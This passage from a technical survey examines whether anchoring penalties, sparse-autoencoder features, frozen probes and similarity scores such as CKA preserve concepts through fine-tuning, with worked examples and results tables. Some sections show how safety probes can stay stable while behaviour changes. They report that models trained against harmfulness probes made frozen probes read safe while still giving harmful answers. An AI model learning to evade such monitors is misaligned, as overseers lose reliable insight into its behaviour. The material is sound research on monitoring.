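| Vicuna | Replaying old examples | 49.7 | −3.8 |
| Vicuna | Matching raw MLP outputs | 51.31 | −0.96 |
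| Vicuna | SAE-FD | 53.50 | −0.69 |
| Mistral | Matching raw MLP outputs | 56.80 | −3.33 |
| Mistral | SAE-FD | 57.13 | −1.47 |

Anchoring greatly reduced forgetting here. Without it, Vicuna's score on meeting summaries fell from 62.6 to 16.0 by the end of the series, while with SAE-FD it fell only from 64.2 to 62.2. But matching the raw outputs without an SAE provided most of the benefit on Vicuna. Adding the SAE raised Vicuna's average score by about two points and halved Mistral's forgetting.

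Those gains may be real, but the experiments are noisy. When Zhang and colleagues varied ρ on Llama-2, backward transfer was +0.06 at 0.10, −0.46 at 0.15, −0.51 at 0.25 and +0.63 at 0.35. These values show no clear trend, so differences of less than about a point are hard to interpret. This applies to most of the gap between the two loss terms and to the difference in forgetting on Vicuna.

The evidence for the adaptive λ is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues compared it with only one fixed value, 1, but on some tasks the adaptive λ stayed well above 1. On meeting summaries, it fell from 10 to 4.8. A fixed λ of 5 might have worked just as well.

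### What SAE-FD's dictionary describes

Zhang and colleagues also found that, on TRACE inputs, the frozen SAE explained 94.65% of the variance in the original Vicuna's MLP outputs and 90.29% after training on all eight tasks. They call this loss marginal. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) nearly doubled, from 5.4% to 9.7%, but the SAE is still far from failing. They didn't run the same test on a model fine-tuned without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of this stability comes from the penalty. SAEs trained before fine-tuning often reconstruct the fine-tuned language model's activations well without any anchoring.

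It's doubtful that this SAE's features are good concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained it on only the last token of each text, with up to 2,000 texts from each source. The eight sources they name would supply at most 16,000 vectors, fewer than the dictionary's 32,768 entries. A dictionary with more entries than training examples can reconstruct its data well even if most entries don't represent anything in particular. SAE-FD then applies the dictionary to every token of the anchor examples, although the dictionary was trained only on last tokens.

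Faber and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the penalty works by protecting concepts. Their method, SAGA, trains image models on a series of tasks and fits a new SAE after each one. It uses the SAE to find the directions that matter most around each stored image, penalises movement along those directions, and then discards the SAE. In their main experiments, the SAEs had fewer features than the hidden state has dimensions, so they couldn't separate many overlapping concepts. SAEs with more features did about as well. Reduced forgetting is therefore weak evidence that the features in the penalty are meaningful.

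Comparing features directly, as SAE-FD does, worked about as well as using SAGA's directions when the image model was already pretrained. Direct comparison gave 78.5% accuracy on one dataset, where SAGA's directions gave 76.0%, and 59.0% on another, where they gave 61.6%. The two penalties weren't equally strong, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice of directions.

Faber and colleagues also derive a bound on how much a frozen readout can change. Roughly, the score of a linear probe with coefficients w is stable to the extent that w lies within the protected directions. Drift along the rest of w can still change the score. For example, if the penalty protects only the first two entries of the hidden state and w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), a movement of 1 along the third entry changes the score by 0.8 without increasing the penalty. They didn't measure how much of a readout falls outside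 the protected directions, and doing so for an actual safety probe would be an easy and useful check.

### Other feature penalties for language models

Constraining language models through SAE features slightly predates these methods. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a feature-level constraint in preference training, where developers usually constrain the model's outputs with a KL-type term.

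Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, provide better evidence that features are a useful unit to protect. Using existing SAEs for Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, they tested whether a simple linear rule could tell the units relevant to a task from the others. The rule scored an AUC of 0.87–0.88 with SAE features, but only 0.50, no better than chance, with individual neurons. Protecting one task's weights constrained the features of other tasks 91–96% as strongly as its own. Protecting its features instead reduced this to 43–61%, which is more selective but still constrains other tasks substantially.

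The penalty applies only when a feature's average change exceeds a set limit. A second term pushes the features that the new task uses to change by at least a minimum amount, in either direction, so that the model can't satisfy the penalty by learning nothing. This may help with learning, but it would be a strange requirement for a feature whose label the developer wants to keep.

A budget on the average change can also miss rare features. Suppose a feature fires at a strength of 10 on one token in a thousand, then disappears during fine-tuning. Its average change is 0.01, so if the budget is larger than that, the penalty is zero.

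One version of the method stores 200 examples from each earlier task and protects every feature on them. On TRACE it matched SAE-FD with about a third of the compute per training step. The other version stores no old data. For each task, it keeps only a 197 KB list of how much the task uses each feature. During training on a new task, it compares the model with the original on the new task's data and limits changes to the features that the new task doesn't use. This version had the best average of the methods that neither stored old data nor added parameters for each task, but with Gemma, its lead over elastic weight consolidation on TRACE was within the variation between random seeds.

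The version without old data has the same limitation as the developer who uses only mathematics problems as anchor data. It can keep a malware feature inactive on those problems, but it can't check that the feature still activates when someone asks for malware.

Peng and colleagues avoid this by computing their feature penalty on harmful prompts. They trained an SAE on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refused, and chose the 100 features most important for safety. During fine-tuning on harmless tasks, they penalised the squared change in those features. They also tested a weight constraint, which blocks updates that would change certain layers' outputs on harmful prompts, both on its own and combined with the feature penalty. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over three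 fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

(For Llama-2 with weights only, the paper prints an average of 17.8, but its three task scores average 14.5.)

Holding 100 features in place cut unsafe responses by half or more in every model, a large effect for such a narrow penalty. However, the weight constraint did better in all four models, and on Mistral, adding the feature penalty to it made the results worse. As with ProCon, a comparison with randomly chosen features would help show whether the choice of features matters.

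### Do kept features keep their meaning and effect?

Morelli and colleagues partly test whether features keep their meaning. Feature overlap measures whether the same features fire on the same images, and a feature that still fires on the same images has probably kept its meaning. But they measured overlap on ImageNet test images, which closely resemble the anchor data, so a feature for X-rays could change a lot without affecting the score.

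Like Mukhoti and colleagues, they used the original CLIP's class vectors as fixed classifiers, but on four datasets other than ImageNet. Average accuracy was 86.7% for the original model, 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.8% after SAE-FT. The original model's linear readouts therefore still worked on these datasets after SAE-FT. Squared-distance matching also scored 87.8%, so this benefit doesn't require an SAE dictionary.

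Zhang and colleagues have less evidence about whether features keep their meaning. They measured reconstruction and task scores, but not whether individual features kept responding to the same inputs. Reconstruction can stay good even when features start responding to different inputs, as happened in the chat models.

Neither paper tests a kept feature's causal role by turning it up or down before and after fine-tuning and comparing the effects. This would be easy in CLIP, where the anchored vector goes straight into a linear classifier. A feature's contribution to a class score is therefore its strength times the dot product of its direction with the class's coefficients. SAE-FT trains the classifier along with the encoder, so these dot products can change, and a developer could compare them with the original ones. Morelli and colleagues report that the active features point more towards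 the correct class after fine-tuning (an average cosine of 0.086, up from 0.058), but this measures which features the model uses rather than what each of them does.

SAE-FD places its anchor at the last MLP, where a feature's effect has little room to change. Zhang and colleagues trained only small add-ons to the attention layers, so the MLP keeps its original weights and its output can change only if its input from earlier layers changes. After the MLP, only a rescaling step and the output matrix remain, and both also keep their original weights. Adding a feature's direction to the MLP's output therefore pushes towards the same next tokens as before, apart from differences in the rescaling.

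This stability wouldn't carry over to a probe or a label at layer 12. SAE-FD constrains the earlier layers only indirectly, through their effect on the last MLP's input, and many trainable layers lie between layer 12 and the output. Ning and colleagues' method can be applied at any layer with a suitable SAE, so it is a better starting point for testing whether features in the middle of a model keep their effects.

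### Choosing a concept's position in advance

Developers could also decide where a concept should go before the model has learned it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, do this during initial training. There is no earlier checkpoint to copy. Their loss instead pulls a few labelled examples towards a direction chosen in advance:

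1 − z·v

where z is the example's hidden state, scaled to length 1, and v is the chosen direction. Another term pushes examples apart so that they don't all cluster together.

In one experiment, small autoencoders were trained to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them, with red assigned to the first number. About 83 labelled examples out of roughly 96,000 were enough.

Unlike the fine-tuning papers, this one includes a causal test. In a selected model, removing the component along the red direction made the model reconstruct red as dark grey. The error on red rose from 0 to 0.28, and lime, cyan and purple were unaffected. Permanently deleting the weights for the first number in the model's internal representation, which encoded red, at first destroyed cyan too, because the model used the same number to represent red's opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by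 pushing all colours away from that number early in training, before pulling red towards it. Deletion then removed only red, although how cleanly it worked varied a lot between the 60 runs.

In principle, a developer could keep applying the same loss during later training so that the concept stays in the same position at every checkpoint. Fraser and Wielopolski didn't test further training, and a language model is much harder to organise than a colour space. They point out that a transformer might bypass the anchored position by carrying the concept through its residual connections, which pass information directly from earlier layers to later ones. The concept could then be readable at the anchored position while the model relied on a copy elsewhere.

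## Can a concept look unchanged inside the model while its role changes?

It can, in at least four ways:

- Later layers start to use the same hidden state differently.
- The hidden state moves only slightly, but in a direction to which the model's outputs are very sensitive.
- The concept's direction keeps its effect, but different inputs now activate it.
- Hidden states stay in place on the anchor data and drift on other inputs.

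An anchoring penalty can stay low through all of these, and a frozen probe can keep giving sensible scores through most of them.

### The same hidden state with a different effect

Suppose one entry of the hidden state at layer 12 measures how harmful a request is, and for some request it is 1.5. A later layer multiplies this entry by a weight of +2 and adds the result, +3, to the model's logit for refusing, a score that the model converts into a probability. If nothing else affects the decision, the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. Further training then changes the weight to −2 but leaves the hidden state at layer 12 unchanged. The contribution becomes −3, and the probability of refusing falls to about 5%.

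In this example, a penalty on the hidden states at layer 12 is zero, a frozen probe at that layer gives the same score as before, and every SAE feature keeps its strength. L2 anchoring would detect the change in the weight. A KL penalty computed on requests like this one would also detect it, with a value of about 2.7, but one computed only on mathematics problems might not.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse how hidden states and outputs can change separately in two-layer linear networks, where the hidden state is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Changing W₂ alone alters the output but not the hidden states. Conversely, in a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden states of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's predicted class for any training image. In the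 linear networks, a linear probe fitted at the start soon failed as the weights drifted among solutions with identical outputs. So we can't tell whether a model's behaviour has changed from whether a probe still works.

Ordinary training has less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues find that in the solutions most robust to random noise in the weights, the training data determine how the hidden states are arranged, up to a rotation. But the flip from +2 to −2 is still possible in these solutions. If every target output changes sign, the network can fit the new targets by changing the sign of W₂ and leaving W₁ and all the hidden states unchanged.

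It's hard to say how often real fine-tuning changes a concept's role while leaving its representation unchanged. The LDIFS experiment on emergent misalignment might have given an example, but its penalty was probably too weak to hold the hidden states in place. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. They fine-tuned four language models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer changed, then estimated which attention heads and MLPs mattered most to the task by calculating how the effects of a corrupted input would spread through the network. The layers that changed most were largely not the ones with the most important components.

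The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. But Li and colleagues estimated importance in the fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether any component had a different role before fine-tuning.

### Anchoring the last hidden state

Putting the anchor at the end of the network is the best reply to the sign-flip example. A language model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state (after the final rescaling) by an output matrix. If both match the reference model's on an input, every logit matches, so the model behaves the same way on that input. An anchor at an earlier layer gives the same guarantee if the hidden states match at every token and all the later weights are frozen. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses similar reasoning in an experiment that replaces one prompt's hidden state with its paraphrase's, then continues with the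 original later weights to see how much of the difference in output remains.

This reply is correct, but the guarantee applies only to the anchor data and only if the match is exact. If the anchor data are the new training examples, an exact match would also stop the model from learning anything from them. In practice the developer chooses a λ that allows some movement, and each logit then has the same kind of limit as a probe's score:

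|Δlogit| ≤ ‖w‖‖Δh‖

Here w is the row of the output matrix for one token, and Δh is the change in the last hidden state. If w has length 3 and the hidden state moves by 0.5, the logit can move by up to 1.5. With the other logits unchanged, an increase of 1.5 multiplies the token's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which would raise a probability of 10% to 33%. If the hidden state has length 10, the cosine similarity between the old and new states can still be 0.999.

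The same movement can have a larger effect on the odds between two competing tokens. If the rows for "Sorry" and "Sure" both have length 3 and point in opposite directions, it can change those odds by a factor of 20. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives a similar inequality for the whole output distribution, replacing w with a Jacobian, a table of how much each output probability changes with each entry of the hidden state.

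These worst cases occur only when the hidden state moves directly along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement of 0.5 in a random direction typically has a component of only 0.5/64 along w, so it changes the logit by about 0.02. Whether a small drift matters therefore depends mostly on its direction.

### Sensitive directions

Hidden states have many directions that hardly affect the output and a few that affect it a lot. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At five depths in each model, they calculated how much a small movement in any direction would change the next-token predictions, as measured by KL divergence. For each prompt, they summarised the sensitivities λ₁, λ₂ and so on as an effective number of directions:

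(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four equal sensitivities give a value of 4, while one much larger than the rest gives about 1. The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. It rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. The predicted KL closely matched the observed KL when hidden states were pushed along random directions at 14 strengths.

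A squared-distance anchoring penalty is the same for any two movements of equal length, even if one changes the model's outputs much more. Suppose the outputs respond equally to 30 of 3,584 directions and not at all to the others. A random movement has less than 1% of its squared length in those 30 directions, so a movement of the same length entirely within them changes the outputs about 120 times as much, as measured by KL divergence.

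A developer could instead weight the penalty by how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If the later layers are frozen, this is close to penalising the KL divergence itself, so it should preserve behaviour better. But it would leave nearly 99% of the directions free to move, including any that a probe uses but that don't affect the outputs. The sensitive directions also vary by prompt, so the developer would have to recompute them for each one.

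Models tolerate some drift. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where a small change to a normal hidden state has little effect on the output. This tolerance is weaker in some directions, so it doesn't remove the problem.

### Changes in which inputs activate a concept

The feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in chat models can leave a feature's direction and downstream effects intact. Suppose a feature makes the model refuse, and before fine-tuning it fires only on the 1% of prompts that ask for malware. After fine-tuning, it also fires on another 1% that are ordinary debugging questions, so half of its activations are on harmless prompts and the model refuses to help with debugging. A steering test would not reveal this, because turning the feature up by hand still makes the model refuse. To detect the change, the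 developer has to check which inputs activate the feature across a wide range of text.

### Drift outside the anchor data

An anchoring penalty measures changes only on the inputs where it is computed. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, weights that act only on unobserved directions of the input can take any value. For example, suppose one entry of the hidden state is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero on all the anchor data. Then w₂ can go from +1 to −1 without changing any anchored hidden state, but for the input (0, 3) the entry goes from 3 to −3. When Braun and colleagues made this kind of change to their digit networks, the outputs on the original data stayed the same, but the networks made more errors on images with added noise.

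Inputs to a language model don't separate this neatly. The model processes prompts on different subjects with mostly the same weights, which may be why anchoring CLIP on satellite images also reduced drift in its hidden states for everyday photographs. Anchoring on one kind of input tends to stabilize others, but this isn't guaranteed. A developer can easily check by measuring drift on the kind of prompt the probe is meant to detect.

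### What similarity scores miss

Researchers often summarise representation drift with centered kernel alignment (CKA). In CLIP, squared-distance matching kept CKA at 1.00 even though some of the active features changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, had already found that CKA can overstate or understate how similar two representations are.

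In one experiment, researchers took an image classifier's last hidden states for 10,000 training images and moved the hidden states of some images away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered hidden states quickly dropped to about 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. But CKA was high between the early layers of a trained network and those of both an untrained network and one trained on random labels, even though their filters looked very different.

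They also trained a network to produce CKA scores of their choosing. They could make a grid of the scores between every pair of layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3% at worst.

A single unusual input can cause either kind of error. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state carries a concept and is +1 on 50 inputs and −1 on another 50. The second entry is zero on every input until further training raises it to 100 on one of them. A probe that reads the first entry gives the same scores as before, but CKA falls to 0.02. Now suppose both models have that outlier, and further training flips the sign of the first entry on half the inputs in each group. The probe is then no better than chance, but CKA is above 0.999.

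This matters for language models because their hidden states at the first token of a text can be unusually large. A similar effect has misled researchers before. According to Davari and colleagues, the high CKA that others had found between the later layers of large image networks came from a few dominant images.

The CKA score also depends on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the hidden states have far more dimensions than there are inputs. With 100 inputs and random vectors of length 4,096, the score is about 0.98. The bias is usually smaller for real hidden states because they vary mostly along fewer directions, and a corrected version of the score avoids it.

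CKA is also insensitive to the small changes that a working anchor allows. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives an upper limit on the fall in CKA that is proportional to the square of the change in the hidden states. If that change is ten times smaller, the limit on CKA's fall is a hundred times smaller, but the limit on the change in a logit is only ten times smaller.

Other scores have similar problems. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little research on whether such scores track behaviour. In one comparison it covers, orthogonal Procrustes tracked behaviour better than CKA. Procrustes rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, so it too ignores rotations that would make a probe fail. Braun and colleagues tested how well regression could predict one linear network's hidden states from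 another's. On average, the predictions were only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but it defines functional similarity by what an ideal classifier could extract from the hidden states. When the weight flips from +2 to −2, the hidden state carries the same information as before, so it counts as functionally similar under this definition even though the model now does the opposite. The theorem is reassuring for someone who plans to fit a new probe, but it doesn't cover what the model's own later layers do with the information.

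They also analyse stitching, which feeds one network's hidden states through a fitted map into another network's later layers, and show that a fair comparison has to go in both directions. With two checkpoints of the same model, a developer could leave out the map and swap the halves directly. If the old hidden states produce the new behaviour in the new later layers, those layers have changed how they use the hidden states. If the new hidden states produce the new behaviour in the old later layers, the cause is in the hidden states. Both can be true at once. This test would catch the flipped weight, which a similarity score would miss.

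### Concepts that a model represents but doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model's later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. A model can also stop using a concept without losing it. For example, the models Luo and colleagues studied could still interpret synonyms long after they stopped writing them.

Some probes are accurate because they have learned the task themselves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this called a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict the labels. A probe that does well can memorise words, so its accuracy on a real concept is weaker evidence that the model represents that concept.

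To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. The two standard tests are ablation, which removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction d of length 1, and steering, which adds more of it:

ablation: h′ = h − (h·d)d

steering: h′ = h + αd

If h is (10, 3) and d is the second axis, ablation gives (10, 0) and steering with α = 2 gives (10, 5). Ablation tests whether the model's current output depends on the concept, while steering tests whether adding more of the concept would change the output. Elazar and colleagues used ablation in 2021 to show that a probe's accuracy on a property need not reflect how much the model uses that property. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for combining a probe with steering, since either can mislead on its own.

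Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to label factual statements "True" or "False" and to answer incorrectly. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's choice of answer responded to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

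Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6% of the answers but moved the probe's own score the most. Removing random features changed 1% of the answers.

The gap is narrower in their more careful tests. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Some gap is also expected, since the shared features were chosen for their influence on the output. But the low overlap is a concern for anchoring, because a penalty that protects only a probe's score could mostly protect features that have little effect on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also found little overlap, in two smaller models, between the features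 that produce a probe's score and those that influence the generated text.

### The best direction for reading is rarely the best for steering

Even when a model uses a concept, the probe's direction may be the wrong one to steer with. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. One end of the range was the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept, and the other was a direction that gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within each group.

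For example, suppose the two averages differ by (1, 1), and within each group the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A good probe gives the noisier second entry less weight, so its direction is roughly (1, 0.11). But to turn a typical member of one group into a typical member of the other, you have to move it along (1, 1), which is 39° away from the probe's direction.

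Pushing harder along any direction changes the output more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. A developer who steers only along a probe's direction could therefore underestimate the concept's causal role, both before and after further training.

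They also transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 model pairs, steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their performance, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the preset criteria. These models were trained separately, so the result may not apply to successive checkpoints. If it does, training will tend to preserve a concept's readability better than its causal role.

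### Comparing steering before and after training

A steering effect can shrink between checkpoints even if the concept's role hasn't changed. Shafran and Geva show that, for a small push, the change in the probability of words that express a concept is the product of three quantities:

change = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the logits in general, and alignment is how well those changes favour the concept's words. Responsiveness depends on how likely those words already were. If their total probability is p, responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.03 when p is 0.001.

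Suppose capacity is 1 and alignment is 0.5 at both checkpoints, but further training has cut the starting probability of a refusal from 0.5 to 0.001. The estimated effect of the same push falls from 0.25 to 0.016, although the push changes the model's logits as much as before. Measuring the change in logits avoids this problem.

Capacity, responsiveness and alignment also depend on the prompt. Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while poor alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. The developer should therefore use the same prompts at both checkpoints.

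Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the directions that outputs are sensitive to. These probes steered the models 17–118% more effectively than ordinary probes, with only a 3% loss in accuracy at detecting the concept. They seem to be better targets for anchoring, since the model is more likely to use the directions they read.

A steering test that finds no effect isn't conclusive. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe could recover the truth perfectly, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in two settings. Larger pushes can have effects that don't come from the concept being tested. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering one concept with an SAE feature also moved other, unrelated concepts. Ablation can also miss a concept's role if the model keeps a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

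### Training directly on a probed concept

A study from September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), followed frozen and refitted probes through the same training runs. Probes for harmfulness or dishonesty supplied the training signal, and a KL penalty kept the models close to their starting points on ordinary instructions. The researchers trained three models:

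- Llama 3 8B Instruct, after removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests
- Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse
- Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for the work on honesty

For harmfulness, they compared frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. At the end, they also fitted new probes on labelled answers to see whether the concept was still readable.

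The frozen probes stopped being valid measures of harmful behaviour. Their scores suggested the problem had gone away, but the models still gave harmful answers, with average harmfulness above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale in every run that used frozen probes. Training with updated probes did reduce harmful answers. In Qwen, which the researchers trained only with updated probes, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

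Newly fitted linear probes could still read the concept in every case. The table gives their AUC for the runs that used a single linear probe in training.

| Model and concept | Before training | After training, frozen probe | After training, updated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | – | 0.98 |

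So a concept can stay readable to a new probe after the old probe has become useless. But the new probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model does with the concept. Before training, Llama complied with harmful requests even though a probe could separate harmful answers from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.89. After training with updated probes, it complied much less, but the AUC was almost the same.

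The updated harmfulness probes turned by up to about 90° during training, but the concept itself may have turned less. If a concept shows up equally in two entries of the hidden state, a probe on the first entry and a probe on the second are at right angles, yet both can read it. Refitting may also turn a probe somewhat even when the model hasn't changed, as it does with sparse autoencoders, so it would help to measure how far these probes turn when refitted on a frozen model.

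The KL penalty covered only ordinary instructions, and the models' behaviour on harmful requests changed in unintended ways. The selected checkpoints kept at least 95% of the original benchmark performance, and at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Llama answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text.

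This was a much harder test for a frozen probe than ordinary fine-tuning, because the training directly targeted the concept that the probe reads. Training on mathematics problems doesn't do this, so a frozen probe would probably stay valid longer. All the runs used a KL penalty, so they can't show how much the penalty slowed the drift. They do show that a KL penalty on ordinary instructions isn't enough to keep a probe valid when training targets the probed concept.

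## What happens to an anchored concept when the model must learn something new?

Anchoring a concept should cost little when the new task doesn't use the concept, and a lot when the new task uses it differently. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* derives this from a toy model in which a layer stores a feature as a vector φ and a new task reads the layer through a vector w. If the feature has strength 1 on every input, one step of training changes it by

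Δφ = −η(w·φ − β)w

where η is the learning rate and β is the answer the new task wants when the feature is present. Suppose φ and w are both (1, 0). If β is 1, the task already gets what it wants and φ stays put. If β is −1 and η is 0.1, φ shrinks to (0.8, 0), and an old probe on the first entry now reads 0.8 instead of 1. If the feature never appears in the new data, the task loss leaves it alone, although weight decay can still make it fade.

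The worst conflicts come from new tasks that share features with the old ones but use those features differently. This fits the arithmetic experiment in which a KL penalty stopped a model from learning that + and × had swapped meanings, but not from learning Faroese.

The same paper tracked features in a small image model that learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn. The features that mattered to earlier tasks stayed active, but their vectors got shorter. When the researchers rebuilt each old classifier from the features' new directions, accuracy recovered well only for the first task, so the old features had mostly weakened rather than just turned away from their readouts. This limits refitting, which can follow a feature that changes direction but can't restore a signal that has shrunk into the noise. The result comes from one small network, and the researchers call it preliminary.

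Training can also keep acting on a concept long after the model seems to have learned it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measured how much of the loss gradient falls within the directions a probe reads, compared with random directions and with a probe for random labels. It covered 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Probe performance mostly rose and levelled off, but for some concepts the gradient's share peaked early and later grew again. Because the measure squares the gradient, it doesn't show which way training was pushing the concept. Even so, an anchor that held those directions fixed would probably have had to counteract the gradient more than once.

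### Why a fixed reference becomes a worse target

The one-weight example from earlier extends to several tasks. Suppose the best values of the weight for three successive tasks are 4, 8 and 12, the reference starts at 0, and λ is 1. The weight then ends each task halfway between the reference and that task's best value. The developer can leave the reference at 0 throughout, or reset it after each task to the weight's new value.

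| Value the task wants | Final weight, fixed reference | Shortfall | Final weight, moving reference | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

The shortfall grows with every task if the reference is fixed, but stays below 4 if the reference moves, however many tasks follow. A moving reference puts no limit on how far the weight can move from 0, so it suits a developer who wants the model to learn but not one who wants to keep using a probe fitted at 0.

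A KL penalty has the same problem. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, treat it as a compromise between two sets of predictions, those of the original model and those of a model fully fine-tuned on the new task. With weight β on the original, the best compromise is proportional to

(fine-tuned probability)^(1−β) × (original probability)^β

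If the original model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the fine-tuned one gives it 99%, then β = 0.5 leads to 50%. Training longer doesn't raise the probability, because the two terms balance there.

### Anchored Learning

Wang and colleagues propose a target that moves with the model, a method they call Anchored Learning. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task in the ordinary way and freeze it. Then they go back to the original model and train it in rounds. In each round the target, q, is a mixture of the current model's predictions and the frozen copy's:

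q = (1 − α) × current + α × frozen

The model trains to match q, and the next round builds a new target from the result. The default version mixes logits instead of probabilities, with α = 0.5, and runs for five rounds of five passes through the data.

This is nearly the reverse of the anchoring in earlier sections. The frozen model has already learned the new task, so it pulls the model being trained towards that task, and the original checkpoint is only the starting point.

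The mixture limits how far ahead the target can be. For mixed probabilities,

KL(q‖current) ≤ α × KL(frozen‖current)

In the example above, the first target gives the right answer a probability of 50%. Its KL from the current model is 1.61, below the bound of 2.25. If the model matches every target exactly, the probability rises from 1% to 50%, 75%, 87%, 93% and 96%. For mixed logits the bound is α/(1 − α) × KL(current‖frozen), which equals that divergence at α = 0.5, so it isn't very restrictive. Both bounds apply to the target on the training inputs, and the model's own step stays within them only to the extent that training matches the target.

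The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on three separate tasks: synthetic school mathematics (iGSM), medical calculations (MedCalc) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each cell gives accuracy on the task, then the average score on six general benchmarks, both in percent.

| Training | iGSM / general | MedCalc / general | IFEval / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
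| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
| Ordinary, a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

Anchored Learning best balances learning the new task with retaining general ability, but it takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. On the first two tasks, lowering the learning rate achieves most of the same benefit. The model trained with a fixed KL penalty learned less on those two tasks than it did with the other methods in the table, and still lost most of its general ability. This is weak evidence against fixed references in general, since Wang and colleagues used a single penalty strength, and Kaplan and colleagues got good retention from a frozen teacher.

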